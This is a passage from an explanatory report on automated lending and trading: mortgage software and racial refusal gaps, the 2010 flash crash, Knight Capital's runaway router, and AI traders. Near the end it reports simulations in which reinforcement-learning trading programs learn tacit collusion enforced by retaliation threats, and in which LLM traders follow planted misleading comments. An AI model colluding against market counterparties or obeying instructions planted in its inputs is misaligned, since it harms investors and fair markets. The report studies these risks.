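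The rule change for home buyers also moved some credit away from local firms. Among banks lending in the same county, those that made greater use of Desktop Underwriter cut back their small-business lending.

### Who gets the loans

American law bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, and the systems may not use race or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood. To study the effect of this, Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including both the software's recommendation and the lender's final decision.

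Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The software withheld a favourable recommendation from 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, so if every lender had followed it, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average, smaller down payments and higher debts relative to income. Some of these differences may reflect earlier discrimination, for example in hiring, and a system that ignores race still passes them on.

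The next table shows how the gap in refusal rates shrinks as the comparison gets closer. Each figure is the group's refusal rate minus that of White applicants, in percentage points.

| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Those with the same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Those who also had similar finances and used the same lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

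The last row could reflect bias by underwriters or facts missing from the data, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with its White applicants. The stricter lenders also had larger unexplained gaps between Black and White applicants (a correlation of 0.63), while the least strict had almost none. This suggests that tough standards on unrecorded facts account for at least part of the 2 points. The *Journal of Finance* version (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

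A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, when people made most of these decisions by hand, had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. The gap has shrunk a lot since then, but automation arrived alongside tighter enforcement of the law, and we cannot tell how much each contributed. The remaining gap of 2 points still means a quarter more refusals than the White refusal rate of 8%. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also found that the gaps shrink after accounting for creditworthiness, but they call what is left "economically meaningful".

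Research is mixed on whether lenders discriminate less when they take away their staff's discretion. A National Bureau of Economic Research digest, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, describes a study in which lenders that dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable others, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the published version of this research did not account for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was nearly 2 points larger at lenders with fully online applications than at other lenders.

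A change in lending rules may matter more than a change in who or what applies them. Rahman reports that after the 2017 update, approvals rose more in areas with more non-white borrowers.

A more accurate model can also redistribute credit without changing the total. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 8%. Its old model gives 100 applicants in one group a risk of 7% and 100 in another a risk of 9%, so it approves all of the first group and none of the second. A better model splits the first group into 50 people at 4% and 50 at 10%, and the second into 50 at 6% and 50 at 12%. The lender now approves 50 from each group. It makes the same number of loans and expects five defaults instead of seven, but 50 of the loans have moved from the first group to the second.

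The gap between the groups disappears here only because of the numbers in the example, and with other numbers it would widen. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, examined the effect of machine learning on actual American mortgages. Bhutta and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that machine learning might slightly reduce disparities in refusals.

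LLMs could bring back a problem that the mortgage systems were designed to avoid. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang gave leading commercial LLMs real loan applications after altering the applicants' race and credit scores. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that the LLMs recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The researchers also found that the disparities could be eliminated, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. The experiment shows a risk of using LLMs to assess loans, but it doesn't measure bias in current lending, because the models are now more than two years old and no lender was using them to decide these loans.

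### Who controls the systems

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decide what their systems predict and how much risk to accept. The Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees both companies and was still managing them when Bhutta and colleagues wrote in 2024. It reviews the two systems every quarter for compliance with fair lending law.

Lenders can overrule the software on any loan, and in the 2018 and 2019 data they did so on 9% of applications. They refused 10% of applications, while the software would have refused 6%. These figures imply that lenders refused about 6.5% of all applications despite a favourable recommendation and approved about 2.5% despite a negative one, so roughly two in five of the software's negative recommendations ended in a loan.

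Some of these overrides were based on different facts. An underwriter may refuse a loan because the applicant's income could not be confirmed or the house turned out to be worth less than the price. Still, the overrides seem to catch some real risks. Among 48 institutions that made government-backed loans, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind within a year, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and debts.

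The software gives advice on individual loans, but it has much more influence on general lending standards. Lenders cannot inspect the formula, and before 2017 they followed restrictions that Fannie Mae had not disclosed. Control over standards moved from many separate lenders to two companies and their regulator. People have kept using that control, by loosening the debt limits in the 1990s, lifting the undisclosed restrictions in 2017 and later adding rent payments to the facts that Desktop Underwriter considers.

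The mortgage systems are therefore good evidence that a shared rule can change who borrows, how much they borrow and what houses cost, even when the rule is fairly simple and people can overrule it. We can learn little from them about an AI system that could change its own objective or prevent people from correcting it, because Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector could do neither.

The two systems may still have made lenders dependent on them. Before automation, lenders had to hire large numbers of underwriters whenever falling interest rates set off a rush to refinance, and qualified people were sometimes hard to find. Use of the two systems rose sharply during a refinancing rush in 1998. If both failed during another, lenders would be free to assess every application by hand, but they might not have enough underwriters to do it.

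## What have trading algorithms done to markets, and who stopped them?

Trading programs in share and futures markets place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, whereas a mortgage underwriter has days to disagree with the software. People therefore mostly control trading programs by setting limits beforehand or repairing the damage afterwards. These controls did not prevent the well-documented failures of the flash crash in May 2010 and Knight Capital's breakdown in August 2012. Both caused wild price swings, and the second nearly ruined the firm, but neither had much effect on who could borrow.

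### How a market maker earns the spread

Exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell. According to ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, on-book trading made up around 75–80% of European share trading between 2022 and 2025.

The invented book below is for the E-mini, a futures contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index. Its price moves in steps of 0.25 points, or $12.50 per contract.

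| Price | Contracts that buyers want | Contracts that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100.50 | | 300 |
| 1,100.25 | | 200 |
| 1,100.00 | 150 | |
| 1,099.75 | 250 | |

Anyone who wants to sell at once gets 1,100.00, and anyone who wants to buy at once pays 1,100.25. A market maker tries to earn the difference, called the spread, by keeping orders open to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. If it buys ten contracts at 1,100.00 and sells them at 1,100.25, it makes $125 before fees. But if the price drops a full point before it can sell, it loses $500, as much as it earns from four such trades.

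That is why market makers hold few contracts at a time and keep changing their orders. Speed helps, because the exchange fills the earliest order first when several offer the same price. Many high-frequency firms send 90 or more orders for every trade, according to Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Schapiro Talks About Market Structure, 'Flash Crash'* (2010).

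A large seller can use up the waiting orders. Someone who sells 500 contracts into this book gets 1,100.00 for the first 150, 1,099.75 for the next 250, and even less for the last 100. The price recovers only if new buyers arrive.

High-frequency firms both post orders and accept orders that others have posted. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studied every E-mini trade over four days in May 2010 and found that accepting others' orders made up about half of these firms' trading. Prices tended to rise in the second after the firms bought, which fits the theory that they buy from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices.

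### How much trading is high-frequency?

The answer depends on whom we count, as the next table shows.

| Market and date | High-frequency share | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| American shares, 2010 | Over 50% of volume | Firms trading their own money with very fast systems |
| European shares, May 2013, narrow definition | 24% of value, 58% of orders | Firms that identify themselves as high-frequency traders |
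| European shares, May 2013, broad definition | 43% of value, 76% of orders | Any firm's high-frequency trading in a particular share, including that of investment banks |
| E-mini futures, 3–5 May 2010 | 34% of volume | The 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little |

The American figure comes from Schapiro's *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2010). WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reports both European estimates, which ESMA produced. The estimates cover 100 stocks from nine countries, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). Kirilenko and colleagues calculated the E-mini share from trading records.

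All these figures are more than ten years old. They also leave out many algorithms, such as the programs pension funds use to sell shares gradually. Schapiro testified that fully automated systems already executed nearly all orders in American shares in 2010, including orders from investors who had themselves decided to buy or sell.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes, then recovered most of that loss within half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

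Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The last time the company made such a large sale, it combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

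Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells about 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms pass contracts among themselves and volume doubles, the program sells about 1,800, even though no new buyers want to keep them. The program followed a fixed rule, much simpler than a trading system that learns from data, and a person had chosen to leave out a price limit.

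High-frequency firms were among the first to buy and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell 3%. Then, in 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

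These firms had never been willing to hold many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that their trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed. Other buyers had to take the rest, but between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings for the day sold over 80,000 contracts, while those who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

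At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a chain of automatic sell orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could add or cancel orders but could not trade, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to rise. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, mostly while prices were recovering, and its selling did much less damage once buyers had returned.

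The worst falls in individual shares came later. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could decide what to do. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been some disaster they did not know about. Many firms cut back their orders or withdrew completely. The pauses protected the firms that used them but left the market with fewer buyers when they were most needed.

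Some sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. Accenture's stock, for example, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

Most prices were close to normal by 3 p.m. That evening, people at the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Trades closer to that price stood, so someone who had sold at half price got no money back. The SEC later said the process for choosing the 60% threshold was neither clear nor transparent.

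### The dispute over the cause

The official report mainly blamed the combination of a nervous market and the large automated sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The role of high-frequency firms remained in dispute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the trading study, concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version compares the firms' holdings with prices but makes no causal claim from the comparison, because each affects the other.

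Five years after the crash, the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, with spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them (CFTC, 2015). A large fake sell order can make other traders think prices are about to fall. Sarao's orders on the day of the crash amounted to about $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders at the time, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015). James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said the official investigators had the complete order book but did not look for spoofing.

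Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In a proposed settlement that CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. These admissions don't show that prices would have held up without him. In FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, an expert for the CFTC says only that Sarao's program contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

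Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They examined the order book to the thousandth of a second and found that orders far from the current price, like his, had almost no effect on later prices. In their simulation, a large sale and a shortage of long-term investors were enough to produce a crash. They concede that other firms' programs might have reacted to Sarao's orders and scared off buyers. Nobody can rule this out without seeing those programs.

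They also question whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause may have helped to bring this about, so both explanations could be true. The timing is evidence that the pause mattered, but a single crash is not enough to separate its effect from everything else that happened in those seconds.

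### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares, showed how hard it can be for people to stop their own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the fault to one missed server.

Knight used a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.

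Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time, it should stop after ten purchases, but without the counter it keeps buying.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

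Staff could have caught the problem before it cost Knight any money. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. They also could not tell where the holdings were coming from, because the account combined trades from several sources. Knight had no automatic control to stop the router once the firm exceeded its limits.

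It also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight's managers had the formal authority to disconnect the router from the market throughout, and the firm did eventually stop the orders. But for 45 minutes they did not understand the fault well enough to use that authority. This was a brief and expensive case of dependence on software, though the software had no goal of its own and did nothing to resist them.

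### The controls that followed

Regulators and exchanges added several controls after the flash crash. American exchanges could already stop all share trading after a steep fall in the market, but The TRADE reported that they had no common way to halt trading in a single share. The next table includes both old and new controls.

| Control | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | All share exchanges | Stops all share trading after a steep fall in an index |
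| Brief futures pause | The futures exchange | Stops trading for a few seconds when orders would push the price too far |
| Single-share halt | All share exchanges | In the first version, stopped trading in a share that moved 10% in five minutes |
| Price band | All share exchanges | Prevents trades too far from the recent average price |
| Pre-trade limit | The broker | Blocks orders that look wrong or would take a customer or the broker over a set limit |
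| Kill switch | The trading firm or broker | Stops a system from sending orders, and often cancels those still waiting |

Exchanges introduced the single-share halts in June 2010, first for companies in the S&P 500. A halt takes effect only after the price has moved, whereas a price band blocks the extreme trade. The bands grew out of what ICI, the American fund industry's association, called a "volatility plan". For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it for less than $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes and approved clearer rules for cancelling trades.

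The market access rule of November 2010 requires brokers to block orders of an unreasonable size or price, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take the broker or a customer over a set credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. After Knight's failure, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that firms also need kill switches, which halt a system when it malfunctions.

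### Have the controls worked?

The Knight incident was an early test of the new halts and cancellation rules, with mixed results. In FindKnowDo's *Chairman Schapiro Statement on Knight Capital Group Trading Issue*, Schapiro credits the rules with limiting the harm to the market, but she was not a neutral judge because her agency had introduced them. Prices still moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

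The pre-trade limits failed because Knight had not set them up properly. The market access rule had applied to the firm since July 2011, and in March 2012 its chief executive signed a defective certificate, believing that Knight complied. If Knight had linked the troubled account's $2 million limit to the router, it could have blocked the orders long before the unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule. Knight lost almost 40 times as much from the fault, which probably gave other firms a stronger reason than the penalty did to check their own systems.

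The post-2010 rules faced a second test on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares. Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia, describes the rules as inadequate to protect investors that day. It is a weak source for so broad a claim, but funds were already known to be vulnerable. Schapiro had testified that they made up nearly 70% of the trades cancelled after the flash crash. Trading halts can also make a fund harder to price, because traders have to guess its value when they lack current prices for some of the shares it holds.

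Markets came under heavy strain again in spring 2025. ESMA (2025) reports that European share prices fell sharply and then rebounded quickly, and judges that markets were resilient. That resilience is encouraging, but it does not show how much the controls contributed.

The evidence is strongest for controls that prevent a specific mistake. A price band can prevent a trade at one cent, and a properly connected limit can stop a runaway order router. The case for relying on trading halts in a general panic is weaker, because a halt gives people time to return but cannot make them buy.

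### From security prices to credit

A program that moves a company's share price can affect the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors require before they provide money. Moving the price does not by itself determine who gets a loan.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and wants to raise $200 million. At $40 a share it must issue 5 million new shares, which leaves its existing owners with 95.2% of the company. At $20 it must issue 10 million, which leaves them with 90.9%. Some companies would postpone a new factory rather than dilute their owners that much.

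A fall in bond prices similarly makes it more expensive for a company to borrow. A bond that will pay $105 in a year yields 5% if it costs $100 today. If its price falls to $98, it yields 7.1%, and investors will expect about the same yield from any new bond the company issues. If the company borrows $200 million, that adds about $4.3 million a year in interest. Banks may also read a falling share or bond price as a warning and charge more for loans.

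None of this happens unless the low price lasts until the company raises money. Companies issue shares and bonds only occasionally, usually after days or weeks of preparation, and can often wait out a brief fall in price. Accenture did not have to raise money at one cent a share. Its existing loans did not change, and a bank considering a new one would have looked at its earnings and debts as well as its share price.

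Aldrich and colleagues note that hundreds of billions of dollars of share value vanished and then reappeared during the flash crash. Share values are not part of the money supply, so the crash did not destroy money in the sense used here.

A short disruption can still do lasting harm to a firm or an investor. Knight's losses left it with less capital than regulators required, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading company. An investor who has borrowed against shares may have to sell them when prices are lowest if the lender demands repayment.

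A loss of investor confidence could do longer-lasting harm. Brokers told the SEC that individual customers had pulled back from shares after the flash crash. If enough investors stayed away, or demanded an extra half a percentage point of return a year because they no longer trusted the market, the company raising $200 million would have to earn another $1 million a year to satisfy them, even if trading ran smoothly on the day it issued its shares.

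Credit is more exposed to price falls that last days or weeks. In spring 2025 investors sharply raised the extra interest they demand on company bonds over safe government bonds, so companies that could not postpone borrowing faced higher costs. ESMA links that turbulence to American tariff announcements and a change in German fiscal policy.

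## Would AI traders act alike in a crisis, or collude?

The programs behind the 2010 flash crash followed fixed rules. Newer systems learn from experience or interpret the news, and researchers worry that they might all sell at once in a crisis, or learn to earn more by competing less. The evidence comes from mathematical models and simulated markets, which show what could happen under given conditions but not how likely it is.

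### When running is the best choice

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, a paper they revised in July 2025, model investors who have just seen a shock. Each can run, by selling assets or withdrawing funds, or stay. A crisis follows if the share of investors who run reaches θ, a number that measures how resilient the financial system is. An investor who runs gets nothing. One who stays pays a cost c and receives b if there is no crisis. With b at 10 and c at 4, the payoffs are:

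| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | +6 | −4 |

Suppose there are 100 equal investors and θ is 0.4. An investor who stays gains 6 if 39 others run and loses 4 if 40 do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others do, and staying is worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis is below 60%.

Investors in the model don't know θ exactly. Each has a slightly inaccurate private estimate and runs if it falls below some cut-off. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so any share of runners from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. For that investor, the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ, and staying is worth θb − c on average. This equals zero when

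θ* = c / b = 0.4.

The system suffers a crisis whenever its resilience is below the threshold θ*. At a resilience of 0.35, it would survive if 70% of investors stayed, but too many run.

### How speed and shared data change a run

Danielsson and Uthemann then let a fraction μ of the investors be AI systems, which always get out in time. People who try to run succeed only with probability p, and otherwise end up in the same position as those who stayed. The threshold becomes

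θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If half of people's attempts to leave fail, the resilience the system needs to survive is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 when half the investors are AI and 0.4 when all are. Slow exits happen to protect the system, because a failed attempt to leave takes nothing out of it. Faster AI investors remove that protection, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 survives in the first two cases and fails in the third.

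More accurate private estimates do not move the threshold, but they prevent some needless selling and make a real run more complete. In the version where every attempt succeeds, suppose the errors in investors' estimates are spread evenly. If estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1, about 65% of investors run when resilience is 0.35, and 15% run needlessly when it is 0.45. If the largest error is only 0.01, everyone runs in the weaker system and nobody runs in the stronger one.

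Shared information is more dangerous. If investors also see a public signal that is precise compared with their private estimates, the same system may either remain stable or collapse, depending on what the signal leads investors to expect of one another. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI systems will give such signals more weight, because firms train them in similar ways and buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global. A false report could then start a run that causes a crisis.

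A run of this kind would affect credit much more than the flash crash did. Institutions that fear for their survival hoard reserves and other safe assets and cut lending. AI traders could therefore reduce the supply of credit even if they don't assess borrowers.

The paper does not estimate b, c, p or μ, so its formulas cannot show how close any real market is to the threshold. And not every investor can run. A bank that has made a five-year loan usually cannot demand the money back tomorrow, however fast its software is. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm markets after small shocks and to get around trading halts that stopped simpler programs. Both conjectures are reasonable, but the model does not test either.

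One of their remedies is emergency central bank lending that starts without human approval once prices fall by a set amount. Investors who know that prices cannot fall much further have less reason to run. This would automate a decision about central bank money, but people would still write the trigger, so the decision would be a delegated one.

### Do LLMs follow the crowd?

Herding means copying other traders instead of acting on one's own information, and it can be sensible. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Two traders get hints that it is worth 100 and buy. A third gets a hint that it is worth 0. Taken together, the three hints imply a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100, so if the price is still 50, the third trader should ignore the private hint and buy. But if the first two purchases have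 already pushed the price to 84, the third trader should sell.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 herding experiment with LLMs in place of the original 32 finance professionals. They gave the LLMs instructions close to the originals and averaged the results across Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

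| | LLMs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions based on others' trades instead | 0–9% | About 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the LLMs did ignore their own information, they traded against the trend instead of herding with it.

The LLMs sometimes relied too much on their private hints and missed profits they could have made by learning from earlier trades. Hansen and Lee then told the LLMs how to maximise profit, as a financial firm probably would. With this guidance, the LLMs based trades on other traders' decisions when this was profitable, though they were still reluctant to herd. A firm's instructions can therefore make LLMs trade less independently than they did in the first experiment.

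Small changes in presentation mattered too. The LLMs behaved much as before when green marked a good hint and red a bad one, but they made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped the colours.

Other simulated markets also give mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which LLM traders kept prices near an asset's fundamental value, which suggests fewer bubbles. But those traders knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate the value directly, which investors in a new technology company cannot do. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), adding LLM traders made an asset's later returns lower the closer it was to its all-time high, a pattern in real markets that the simpler simulated traders could not reproduce. Some of the LLMs were also averse to losses, and how averse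 they were depended on reference points such as the purchase price.

### Acting alike without copying

AI traders can herd less and still trade alike. Suppose ten funds use the same LLM and read the same false report that a bank is failing. Each fund's LLM relies entirely on its own information, and all ten funds sell. This isn't herding, because no fund copied another, but their behaviour is perfectly correlated.

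In Hansen and Lee's experiment, relying on private information made traders act less alike because each received a separate hint. If they relied on shared data instead, they would act more alike. Hansen and Lee also cite a finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that LLMs' answers varied less than people's, and they saw a similar pattern in their own results.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly different LLMs trade. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in price, asset value, recent trend and analysts' views. Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's value, so the researchers removed the part of each model's order explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left.

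The leftover parts of two models' orders were more alike when both models were more capable on general tests unrelated to finance. Capability and whether the same company made both models together accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the test. Sharing a maker had no clear effect of its own, so buying models from several suppliers may protect a market less than hoped.

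If each of N traders' leftover orders has variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, then the variance of their average order is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

Only the second term shrinks as more traders join. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so a thousand such traders would cancel out only about half of the variance, while a thousand independent traders would cancel out nearly all of it.

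The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Part of the trend may also arise because weak models give erratic answers that don't match other models' answers. The leftover orders are not all mistakes, since two good traders might reasonably react to an analyst's view in the same way.

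To see how similar behaviour affects prices, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each simulation used one LLM (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash) and varied the share of traders it controlled. The other traders bought and sold at random. The LLM traders saw a noisy estimate of the true value, and the more of the market they made up, the closer the price stayed to that value. When all the traders were LLMs, the price differed from the true value by an average of between 1.3 and 2.1. Gemini had the smallest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value.

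The researchers then showed every LLM eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. If the true value was 120 and the price 100, an LLM that believed the comments would think the asset overpriced and sell. In markets made up only of LLMs, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With neutral comments, all of the orders from Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini had pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading comments, only 42% of Sonnet's orders did, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

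The comments also told the LLMs to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily they obey planted instructions. And the simulation had no well-informed investors who could profit by buying the underpriced asset. Live markets have such investors, although they may run short of money in a crisis.

The two simulations fit Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that shared information can lead traders to make similar trades, but they don't test the model of a run. The LLM traders had no lenders who could withdraw funding, and none of them lost money just because others got out first. A market with little herding and very accurate prices in normal times could still be vulnerable to a run when the shared information is wrong.

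Central banks plan to study this themselves in *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are running with the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. The project will use a simulated market to compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with managers that run on LLMs, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Fixed rules are a more demanding comparison than the random traders that Ross and colleagues used. The launch notice, last updated on 4 June 2026, describes the project's aims and design and lists it as ongoing.

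### How trading programs learn to hold back

To collude, traders would have to act differently than if each considered only today's profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that programs could learn to do this without communicating. The programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, here trading profit.

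Their main simulation has two programs that know what an asset is worth and trade with traders who do not. Every purchase pushes the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for both programs. In an invented example, the asset is worth $112, its price starts at $100, and the price rises by $1 for each unit that either program buys.

| Orders | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
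| Each buys 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| Each buys 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| A buys 4.5, B buys 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

In the first row, the programs compete as usual, and neither can gain by changing only its own order. In the second row, they act like a cartel and both earn more. But either could earn still more for one round by buying extra, as A does in the third row. Human cartels discourage this by threatening to retaliate.

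The programs learned something similar. Each keeps a table that rates every possible order in every situation, where a situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value. After each trade, the program updates one rating:

new rating = (1 − α) × old rating + α × (profit + ρ × best rating in the next situation).

Here ρ, the weight on future profit, is 0.95 in the main simulations, and α, the speed of learning, is 0.01. If the old rating is 300, the profit is 18 and the best rating in the next situation is 320, then the new rating is 300.22. The program usually picks the order with the highest rating but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

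When there was little random trading, the programs ended up placing small orders as long as the previous round's price had moved only moderately, and large orders after a big move. The large orders worked as a threat against trading more. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more for a single round, it earned extra in that round, but in the next both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Without such interference, the programs earned about 10% more than under competition, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. This extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the previous round's price from the programs, which is good evidence that it depended on the threat.

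Heavy random trading makes the threat useless, because the previous price then reveals little about what the other program did. Yet profits stayed above the competitive level because of a flaw in how the programs learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Large orders lose the most when random trades move the price the wrong way. After a bad loss, a program gives the order a low rating and rarely tries it again, so it never corrects the rating. A lucky gain has no lasting effect, because the program repeats the order and soon corrects the rating. Each program therefore ends up avoiding large orders too much, which raises the other's profits.

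### When the collusion breaks down

Retaliation fails if random trading is heavy or if too few investors trade without regard to news about the asset's value, because the price is then a poor record of what the programs did. Programs that put less weight on future profit are also less able to sustain the threat of retaliation. Collusion that rests on bad learning weakens when there is less random trading. Adding more competing programs weakens both kinds of collusion.

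In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues write that more advanced algorithms could disrupt this second kind of collusion. They doubt that any trader would adopt one, because rivals would follow until nobody made much profit. That seems to overstate how stable the collusion is, since a firm could earn a lot before its rivals caught up. All the programs in that version used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, though the researchers do not think collusion depends on this.

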